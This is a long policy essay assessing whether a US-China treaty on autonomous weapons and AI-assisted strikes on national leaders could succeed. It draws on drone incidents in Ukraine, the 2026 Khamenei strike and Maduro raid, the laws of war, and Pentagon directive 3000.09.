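# Would a US-China treaty on military AI fail? The arguments, and the rival frameworks at the United Nations

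## The weapons, the proposed treaty and the case against it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have adopted no treaty. The United States and China have the world's two largest military budgets, so any limit that excluded them would miss much of what it was meant to restrain. Many analysts doubt that the two could make or keep a binding treaty with each other. They have the same doubts about a treaty covering a related use of AI, software that helps an attacker find and kill a country's leaders. As of December 2026, no treaty between the two countries covers autonomous weapons or this software.

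### Four examples

The definition depends on who or what picks the target, not on how sophisticated the machine is. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy gives nearly the same definition in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026): a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator carrying out those tasks.

A landmine meets that test. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in the same article that an anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it. The soldier who buried the mine chose its location but not its victim. Not every government defines autonomous weapons so broadly, and the Pentagon's directive on them excludes mines.

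A warship's automatic missile defence also qualifies. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar, a computer and a rapid-fire cannon on one mount. Because the crew may have only seconds to respond, its automatic mode detects an incoming missile, works out from speed and course whether the missile threatens the ship, and fires. Sailors decide when to switch it on and can switch it off, and it mostly faces open sea and sky. Proposals for a ban would usually allow such weapons.

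In 2024, a Ukrainian unit reportedly released drones near Bakhmut that flew to an area, searched it, and attacked the people and vehicles they found there. Most campaigners have this kind of weapon in mind. In Rickli's view, the change AI has brought is this ability to attack "a target that was not predetermined" while adapting to the surroundings.

Decision-support systems, a separate category from autonomous weapons, find, rank or recommend targets while a person formally decides on the attack. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a Russian example from 2023, in which machine vision identified types of weaponry in reconnaissance footage and produced a list of coordinates to strike. People still made the decision, but an officer with a long list and little time may approve nearly everything on it. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons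 would not cover such a system, however heavily the officer relied on it.

Most of the AI on drones in Ukraine sits between these cases. An operator chooses a target on a screen, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that AI guidance makes strikes more effective and that a human still decides on the strike. Because a person has selected the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but its makers could turn it into one by changing the software.

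### The deaths near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia

People who argue that autonomous weapons have already killed usually cite two incidents in Ukraine. The evidence for one incident is quite different in kind and strength from the evidence for the other.

The Bakhmut story became public in June 2026, about two years after the event. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told it to New Scientist at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, a military unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where they began searching for targets and attacking them. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. The unit then flew piloted drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers and one truck" among the targets hit.

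Kokhanovskyy is the only source for all of this, and he was not there. Nobody watched the attacks as they happened, so the unit inferred the deaths from what it saw afterwards, on a stretch of front where many other weapons were also killing people. Gerald Mako, a researcher on military AI, notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, since it officially fields no such weapons. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. According to an earlier item in Small Wars Journal (2026), he wants Ukraine to change its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones.

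The account may still be true. It is specific, it describes something technically quite feasible in 2024, and in it he concedes that his side did what its rules forbid. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) also reports that other officials at the event spoke of talks between the government and defence companies about loosening the rule. Kokhanovskyy called the mission a test that Ukraine never extended, and one academic took this to mean that the army had found it more effective to keep people involved. Some later writing, including *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) by the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, treats the deaths as established, which is more than the published evidence supports.

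It is also unclear whether the case was the first of its kind. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) noted that the panel did not make clear whether those drones had killed anyone.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators concluded that the drone was autonomous. The New York Times published an investigation in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the grounds for their conclusion. The drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which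 was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the drones. Its memory was not encrypted, so they could read the stored images of the terrain and the code, which by their account showed what kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

A drone with no antenna and no signal has no remote pilot, but it might be following a programmed course to a fixed point. An onboard computer shows that the drone could process images, but it might have been there only for navigation. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mainly on the code, and the experts who described the code work for one side in the war. Outside checks covered only some of the evidence. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two other drones, and The Insider reports that Nvidia confirmed from photographs that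 the part was its Jetson Orin. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

There was some warning before the strike. On 3 July the Ukrainian journalist Костенко (2026) reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that the radio specialist known as "Flash" had said Russia was using an autonomous Molniya on a large scale over the city. Ukrainian officials date the first Russian tests there to May. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls the July strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. That seems fair if "documented" means documented by Ukraine and partly checked by others.

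Russian operators had aimed the drone at that petrol station, and the software was to find a propane tank by itself on the approach. The drone failed to get round a building, blew up short of the station's tanks, and killed three people who were sheltering nearby. The software had not chosen to kill them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". If Kokhanovskyy is right, the Bakhmut drones fit the definition much more closely, because they were looking for people on the ground.

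Neither incident involved American or Chinese forces, but they matter to a treaty between the two countries because the weapon is no longer hypothetical and its parts are cheap and on general sale. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces in Crimea are also testing AI that selects its own targets, according to Meduza, which knew of no deaths from those tests.

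### What a treaty would have to settle

A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it. If one state breaks it, the others may demand redress or stop meeting their own obligations. A political declaration only announces what governments intend to do, so they can abandon it without breaching a legal duty. A declaration is also much easier to obtain, because an American president can endorse one alone, whereas a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

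The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one government can block a text by objecting. The UN General Assembly uses majority voting, which lets most states adopt a text over the objections of the rest. But a state does not become party to a treaty by being outvoted, so a majority could adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons that places no new obligations on the United States or China.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already binds both countries. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid causing civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and take precautions such as verifying the target. The dispute is over whether these duties are enough. On one view, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for what it does, including for the precautions taken beforehand. Castellanos-Jankiewicz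 replies that the law assumes a person decides on each attack separately, and that prosecutors must prove intent. A commander who sends a drone into a jammed area, where nobody can see what it strikes, would probably escape conviction for deaths he did not foresee. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable.

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. Arms-control inspectors have traditionally counted missiles, launchers and warheads. With autonomous weapons, the forbidden feature may be in the software, so a banned drone may look the same from outside as a permitted one.

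Another question is how much human involvement the law should require. The usual name for the standard is meaningful human control, which the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) places at the centre of much of the debate. States do not agree on what the phrase means or whether to use it. France holds that a human must stay in the decision-making loop. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, and Small Wars Journal notes that it leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate, especially where jamming is heavy. The wording matters in cases like the Bakhmut test, where people decided only where and when the drones would go. Governments could see this as no control at all, or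 as a commander's judgement about a stretch of front where only enemy soldiers were likely to be.

### The argument for failure

The hypothetical treaty would bind the United States and China to limit autonomous weapons, AI used for strikes on leaders, or both. The argument that it would fail has four premises.

1. The military value is too high to give up. A weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams the air, and it does not wait for a tired or distant operator. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the gain from autonomous navigation alone at three to four times the chance of a successful strike. On this premise no major power would forgo such a gain while it expects to fight a capable enemy.

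2. The side that is ahead loses by equal limits. If one country leads in military AI, a rule that binds both equally costs the leader more than the follower. The leader then has little reason to sign, and each side may believe that it is the leader, or soon will be.

3. Compliance cannot be checked without exposing secrets. To learn whether a weapon selects its own targets, an inspector would have to examine the software, and perhaps the data behind it. The same access would tell a rival how the weapon works and how to defeat it.

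4. Violations would go unpunished. No court or police force stands above two nuclear-armed powers. Even a state that caught the other cheating might find no response that would hurt the cheater more than the cheating had gained it.

The premises are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others. An inspection method that gave away no secrets would not persuade a government that thinks the weapons too valuable to give up. If the two militaries were exactly level, neither would have a lead to protect, but they still could not check each other's compliance. The premises overlap somewhat, since undetected cheating also goes unpunished, but the claim about punishment is broader because it also covers open violations. A defender of the treaty therefore has to answer all four, since any one of them, if strong enough, could keep the two governments from signing or make them break what they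 signed.

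## AI for strikes on a country's leaders

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill, capture or cut off an enemy's political or military leadership. Armies attempted such strikes long before they had AI. The United States and its allies bombed leadership targets in Iraq in 1991, including Saddam Hussein, and in 2003 Washington brought forward its invasion because it thought it had located him. He survived the air attacks in both wars. The hard part was finding him, and AI can help by searching more messages, images and records than human analysts could review.

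Decapitation-capable AI means AI that materially helps an attacker locate and strike leaders or the communications they use to direct their forces. The term has no agreed legal definition, and no published treaty draft appears to use it. Most such AI is decision-support software, not autonomous weapons.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On 28 February 2026, Israeli aircraft bombed the Tehran compound of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, killing him and several of the country's most senior military and security officials. The attack opened a joint US-Israeli war on Iran. Iranian officials at first insisted that he had survived, but state television announced his death the next morning, as Al-Monitor's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026) recounts.

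Nobody seriously disputes that Israel carried out the strike. The Israeli and American militaries had agreed beforehand that Israel would attack Iran's leaders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*. American officials said this was because of each side's capabilities, not because of any legal obstacle on the American side. The American contribution is also on the record, at least in outline. Lopez (2026), in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing a "trigger event" that Israeli forces conducted, "enabled by the U.S. intelligence community". He very probably meant the strike on Khamenei.

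Caine did not describe the intelligence. Press accounts agree that the United States helped establish where Khamenei would be, but differ on who learned that he would be meeting his advisers that morning. JNS's *Israel hacked Tehran's traffic cameras to pinpoint Khamenei's precise location* reports that the CIA learned of the meeting and told Israel. The Israeli officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer credited their own intelligence services.

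The evidence about AI is weaker because almost all of it comes from anonymous sources. Senior Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a new, classified AI platform searches data from Iran for clues to its leaders' whereabouts and habits. In CNN's *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence*, Shalev and Diamond cite one Israeli source who described an AI-powered "target production machine" and said that a team of people validates its recommendations. An official told the Financial Times that Israeli AI tools had sorted data on Iran's leadership. But The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, which relays that account, adds that a CIA human source supplied key intelligence.

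AI therefore probably helped Israeli analysts work through their data. Outsiders can't tell whether they would have missed Khamenei without it. He met his closest advisers almost every week, Israeli intelligence had followed those meetings for much of the previous year, and on the day he was above ground even though war was plainly near. Intelligence officials also have a motive to praise their software in public, because doing so draws attention away from informants. An entry in the incident database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes a stronger claim. *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026) calls AI's role "pivotal", but an AI system wrote the entry from press reports, so it adds no evidence of its own.

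American forces used AI elsewhere in the war. Their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that "a variety of advanced AI tools" sifted data and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints a Washington Post report that the military's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested and ranked targets. The Post's sources were also anonymous, and its report does not connect Claude with the attack on Khamenei.

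The rest of the campaign showed the limits of such tools. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where it expected the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, to gather, but the clerics had met online. They chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had been badly hurt in the February strike. By August he had not used a phone or computer for more than 150 days, which left little for software that searches for digital traces. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026) describes Israeli and American intelligence relying on spies and leakers to learn whether he was alive.

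Iran survived the killings. Israel's military counted more than 250 senior officials dead within about a month, but Iran rapidly replaced them and kept fighting until the two sides reached a deal in June, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). The successors were often more militant. This is evidence against the premise that military AI is too valuable to give up, at least for strikes on leaders. It doesn't refute the premise, because a government may want the option despite disappointing results, and Israel kept using it.

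### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, eight weeks before Khamenei's death, American special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States to face charges of drug trafficking and corruption. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the military had used Claude in the operation. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) summarises the report, which also mentions AI-enabled targeting for the bombing of sites in Caracas. Anthropic said it "cannot comment" on any specific operation. According to The American Bazaar, the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources said the military had access to Claude through Palantir, the contractor that also builds Maven.

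The public record does not show what Claude did, which could have been anything from summarising documents to something much closer to choosing targets. The raid matters to a treaty because the United States carried it out itself and took its target alive, so a rule against killing leaders would not have covered it. The raid also reportedly used a general-purpose commercial model, whereas Israel is said to have built a special platform.

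### When a leader is a lawful target

Two bodies of law apply to strikes on a country's leaders. The UN Charter limits when a state may use force, and international humanitarian law limits how it fights. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* concludes that the attack on Iran plainly broke the Charter, but that Khamenei was probably a lawful target once there was a war. Even if Khamenei was a lawful target, the killing would still be "part of an act of aggression", according to an article of 9 March 2026 on the legal site Verfassungsblog.

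Humanitarian law applies the same targeting rules to leaders as to anyone else. An attacker may target members of the armed forces at any time, but civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm either the enemy's military operations or protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. A politician who approves particular strikes or directs a campaign would usually meet these conditions, but political responsibility for the war or for atrocities is not enough.

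Iran's constitution gave Khamenei supreme command of the armed forces. Two lawyers disagree in the Just Security essay about whether that made him a member of those forces. One holds that a commander-in-chief who regularly directs military operations is a member, so an enemy may attack him at any time. The other regards such a man as a civilian unless he is on the military's rolls, but thinks Khamenei had probably lost his protection from attack through his actions. Both say the title alone is not enough, since that would make the British monarch a target.

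Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, disagrees in *Killing Khamenei* (2026). He argues that Khamenei was a head of state and a religious authority, not a field commander. If constitutional command makes a man a combatant, he warns, then Vladimir Putin is one, and so is Xi Jinping, who chairs China's Central Military Commission. The two lawyers use a somewhat different test, based on what a leader does rather than his title, but it hardly protects presidents any better. They say that Donald Trump, though a civilian, routinely takes a direct part in hostilities and that an enemy may target him while he does.

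Timing is harder still, because a civilian loses protection only "for such time" as he takes part in the fighting, and before an opening strike there may be no fighting to take part in. Israel says it was already at war with Iran. The Just Security essay, written in early March, found that the United States clearly was not at war with Iran until its own first strike. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave the US position that the operations belonged to a conflict that had been going on for years and "at the very least, since June 2025", as quoted in the Open Legal Blog Archive's *laws of war* (2026). Lawfire's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) had already made the similar argument that if a war was under way, it did not matter whether an Iranian attack was imminent.

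Lewis and Zengerle, reporting for Reuters, quote Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, who called the statement "both legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". Even if its reasoning were accepted, it would be of little use in a first clash between the United States and China, because they have no earlier exchange of strikes to point to. A government that opened such a war by killing the other's leader would need a different argument. The Just Security essay suggests that the attacker could treat leaders as participants because they would certainly be directing the fighting within minutes. The two lawyers call this argument novel but "not unreasonable", and point out that it would equally justify a surprise attack on an American president.

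Lawyers also disagree about whether Khamenei's death broke an older norm. A 2 March article on Verfassungsblog (2026) describes it as a new stage in the erosion of the international norm against assassination, and says that neither this operation nor the capture of Maduro came with a credible legal basis. A 15 March article on Verfassungsblog (2026) replies that international law contains no general rule against killing state leaders, although specific rules may protect them in some circumstances. Usher's description of a de facto norm against attacking heads of state in war is consistent with both views, since no treaty ever recorded the norm and it lasted because governments expected others to show the same restraint.

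In American law, Executive Order 12333 forbids government employees to engage in assassination or take part in it indirectly, but it does not define the word. Since 1989, officials have followed an interpretation written that year by the army lawyer W. Hays Parks, under which killing a foreign official in peacetime is assassination but killing an enemy combatant during an armed conflict is not. Usher argues that the Khamenei strike falls outside this wartime exception because no armed conflict existed at the time, and that American intelligence support may therefore have violated the order. That conclusion would not follow under Rubinstein's theory of a continuing war. In any case, the order would do little to reassure Beijing, because a president can rewrite it without asking Congress.

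A treaty that protected leaders would thus create new law. It could not simply write down a rule that both governments already accept.

### Why current definitions leave the software out

The software that helps find a leader is mostly the same software that helps find anything else. Maven combined satellite and surveillance data to propose targets of every kind across Iran. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, points out that the model behind part of this work can also draft a marketing email. Governments follow foreign leaders for many reasons, such as to predict their decisions or prepare for a summit, and much of the analysis would be the same if the purpose were to kill them.

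A person usually orders the strike, too. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, announced that the military could kill any senior Iranian official without further approval from politicians. That delegated very wide authority to officers, not to a machine. A treaty that required a human decision before each attack would have allowed the strike on Khamenei.

Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that such human control can exist in name only, and that the focus on fully autonomous weapons distracts from the decision-support tools armies already use. They cite reports that some Israeli soldiers in Gaza had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. This concern applies less to a head of state, since Israeli intelligence had watched Khamenei's meetings for months. It is more serious in a long campaign against hundreds of lesser officials, where each target gets less scrutiny.

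The definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that governments are negotiating in Geneva does not cover this software. The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) hold these talks in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), applies only to systems that both select and engage a target, and a program that gives an analyst a location does not engage anything. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, states that the working definition would not cover decision-support systems and warns that adding them could force the talks to start over.

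Even a drone that hunted a leader by itself might fall outside the definition. In September 2026 the group's chair put on record how members understood it, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. Only the second clearly counts as autonomous selection. The definition would therefore probably not cover a drone that officers sent after one named general, because they would have chosen the target, but it would cover one sent to attack anyone it recognised as a senior officer.

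### Three possible rules

The most direct rule would forbid attacks on certain people, such as heads of state and government, whatever technology the attacker used. Inspectors would not have to examine software, which is difficult, and a government could hardly conceal that its president was dead or in a foreign prison. The drafters would have to include capture, or the rule would miss a case like Maduro's. They would also have to decide whether the rule covers a leader's death in an attack on a headquarters that was a lawful target. They would need a clause on assistance too, because a party could otherwise give an ally a leader's location and let the ally carry out the attack. Intelligence agencies share such information in secret, so a breach of that clause would be much harder to prove than a breach of the main rule.

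Agreeing on the list of people would also be hard. Generals are combatants, and neither military is likely to give up the right to attack the other's commanders. The list would probably have to be limited to a few national leaders.

The Red Cross recommends that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly (ICRC, 2026). This would rule out a drone that searched for leaders on its own, but it would not have affected the strike on Khamenei, because people had selected him as the target.

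A second approach would prohibit using AI to locate leaders, whatever the software. If the press reports are accurate, such a rule would have covered the Israeli platform. But this use often depends on the questions an analyst asks, not on a separate product. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, shows in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that people and machines select a target in many stages, which include discovering possible targets, gathering information on them, validating them and ranking them. He is writing about autonomous weapons, but the point applies at least as strongly here. A program that translates intercepted calls may be essential to finding a leader without selecting anyone. The treaty would have to say how much help from AI is too much, and there is no obvious threshold.

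Company rules have met the same problem. Anthropic's usage guidelines prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence or conduct surveillance, as Small Wars Journal notes, yet the US military reportedly used it in the raid on Maduro. A foreign government would know far less than the software's supplier about what American analysts ask it, so this rule looks the least workable of the three.

The remaining possibility is a ban on physical or electronic attacks against command links, meant to ensure that leaders can still receive warnings and order their forces to stop. A ban this broad would require the United States to give up the way it now begins a war. Caine said that American cyber and space forces opened the operation against Iran by disabling the country's communications, and early targets included the command centres of the Revolutionary Guards. Military communications are ordinary lawful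 targets, and a commander who left them alone would lose one of the main advantages of striking first.

A version limited to nuclear command links would require less, but the same satellite or cable may carry both nuclear and conventional orders. An attacker might not know which links the treaty protected. Listing them could prevent that confusion, but it would also show a rival where to strike if the treaty failed. Either side could also route ordinary military traffic through a protected link to shield it.

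The best available rule for the United States and China is probably a narrow mutual promise not to attack each other's top national leaders or nuclear command links by any means. It would not mention AI or regulate the software, but it would forbid the software's most dangerous use.

### The danger in a nuclear crisis

Suppose that during a confrontation over Taiwan, one government believes the other can find and kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war. The threatened leaders might attack first, while they still can. They might authorize lower commanders to launch nuclear weapons if contact with the capital is lost, which would make a mistaken launch more likely. Or they might hide and stop using phones, as Mojtaba Khamenei did, which would make it hard to reach them with an offer to end the crisis. Usher expects them to attack, the worst of these responses. He writes that a leader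 who thinks he is on a strike list "acts first" and does not wait for proof that the threat is real.

AI makes the fear harder to dispel. A rival can count missile launchers from space, but it can't see whether an intelligence agency's software has improved, so cautious planners may assume that it has. Washington and Beijing have both said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which requires those humans to be alive and able to communicate. Killing negotiators makes the problem worse. In March Israel killed Ali Larijani, the Iranian official who was conducting indirect talks with Washington. Usher considers this a breach of the old rule that protects envoys, but the 1907 Hague provision he cites covers an envoy who approaches under a white flag, and its application to indirect talks is debatable.

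The Iranian case does not support the prediction that threatened leaders strike first. Israel had killed many of Iran's top commanders in June 2025, and by February the United States had assembled a large force nearby, yet Khamenei neither attacked nor hid. One man's behaviour proves little, though, and he had no nuclear weapons to strike first with. American and Chinese leaders also have reasons to be less afraid than he should have been. Israel had spent years penetrating Iranian networks and recruiting insiders, and it faced air defences far weaker than either great power's. The United States and China also have nuclear submarines and mobile missiles that could retaliate after a leader's death. The danger may be smaller than Usher thinks, but frightened people may not weigh these reassurances calmly during a crisis.

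The same fear gives both governments a reason to agree. According to Usher, the unwritten norm against attacking heads of state long served Washington well, and an enemy of the United States could use the legal arguments for killing Khamenei just as effectively. A promise to spare leaders would also burden the two countries more equally than a limit on drones would, because both have leaders who could be killed and better software doesn't help a country hide its own president. The premise that equal limits hurt the country that is ahead is therefore weaker here than it is for autonomous weapons.

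The other premises still apply. A government could keep its promise for years and break it in the opening minutes of a war, when the targeted leaders' successors would have few responses short of escalation. The threat of nuclear retaliation already discourages such an attack. A treaty could add confidence, before any war, that the other side's planners had taken the leaders off their target lists, but neither side can see the other's lists. Within two months in 2026, the United States captured one president and helped kill another country's head of state, so Chinese officials would want more than a signature before they relied on an American promise.

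## What the United States, China and Russia say against binding limits

Governments seldom state the four premises in their official papers on autonomous weapons. No delegation at the Geneva talks says that it expects to cheat, and few admit that they find the weapons too useful to give up. American and Russian diplomats argue mainly that existing law is enough. China supports a treaty in principle but has proposed defining these weapons so narrowly that the treaty might forbid nothing. The stated reasons still deserve an answer, because negotiators could write a treaty that meets a sincere objection, but not one that satisfies a government that wants to keep every option open.

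### The American case for voluntary rules

The United States holds that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that governments should share good practice instead of negotiating new prohibitions. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing "principles and good practices" that would have created no legal duties. In a 2018 paper, the American delegation argued that autonomy can spare civilians, because a weapon that recognises its target may strike more accurately. On that view, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

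The argument covers only weapons that are more accurate, and a treaty could allow those. Shoker and Dorsey call the public evidence that AI reduces civilian casualties poor and contested, though they are writing mainly about targeting software. The claim that existing law is enough also assumes that someone will apply it, but they report cuts. The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers.

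Researchers at Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute in Beijing, trace the preference for good practices to a belief that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not yet exist and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks. The incidents in Ukraine have made it much harder to argue that such weapons do not exist. The United States has not embraced every voluntary rule either, and declined to sign the declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain.

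### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's own rules are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It bans no particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator.

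A new autonomous weapon also normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

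Many weapons do not need this review. Besides mines, the directive leaves out cyber weapons altogether. A warship's automatic missile defence is exempt as long as an operator supervises it and can stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

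Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical example in which it is hard to tell whether the operator or the weapon chose the target. A brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may no longer be attacking the group that the operator selected. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

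The directive also does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The flexibility is defensible, but it has led officials to describe the rule as stricter than it is. The directive lets the military field fully autonomous weapons after review, yet a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop".

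In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Either no project had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or officials had waived the requirement, which the deputy secretary of defense can do "in cases of urgent military need". Members of Congress have written legislation, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, to make the secretary of defense give notice of such waivers.

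### The order to rewrite it

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently" removed the directive's requirement for human judgment. Later evidence suggests otherwise. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still treated the January 2023 directive as current, and Pentagon officials were citing it in June.

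On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one, although the Pentagon may have adopted a new text without releasing it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed schedule for revision. Annual reviews make it a less dependable sign to foreign governments of what the United States will do in five years.

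In his memorandum, Trump asked for AI that respects the chain of command and that commanders can control, and he did not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment rule. But most of the memorandum concerns faster adoption, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift away from putting governance first. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried update to the rule and asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

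Congress could make the rule harder to change by writing it into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews legal requirements. It would also require a way for operators to intervene, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would rely on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two thirds, and the House committee's version left much more to the Pentagon. Still, senators of both parties accepted binding limits, though Congress could repeal them and no foreign government could enforce them.

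### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove two safeguards from its contract, which barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". According to Human Rights Watch, he then quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". The war on Iran began on 28 February, and the military reportedly still used Anthropic's Claude in it.

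In the June memorandum, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system on which American personnel depend, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. The White House presents this as protection for troops, and a commander has good reason to fear that a supplier might switch off software during a battle. The Pentagon also has a fair argument that elected governments should decide how the country fights. Anthropic's two safeguards, however, limited what the Pentagon could do with the models, which is a separate matter from shutting them off.

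The dispute is limited evidence that Washington would resist a treaty. Washington punished Anthropic for insisting on a limit that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also contain. But a contract with Anthropic would have restrained only the United States, while a treaty would also restrain China. A government can reasonably reject a one-sided limit and still accept a mutual one.

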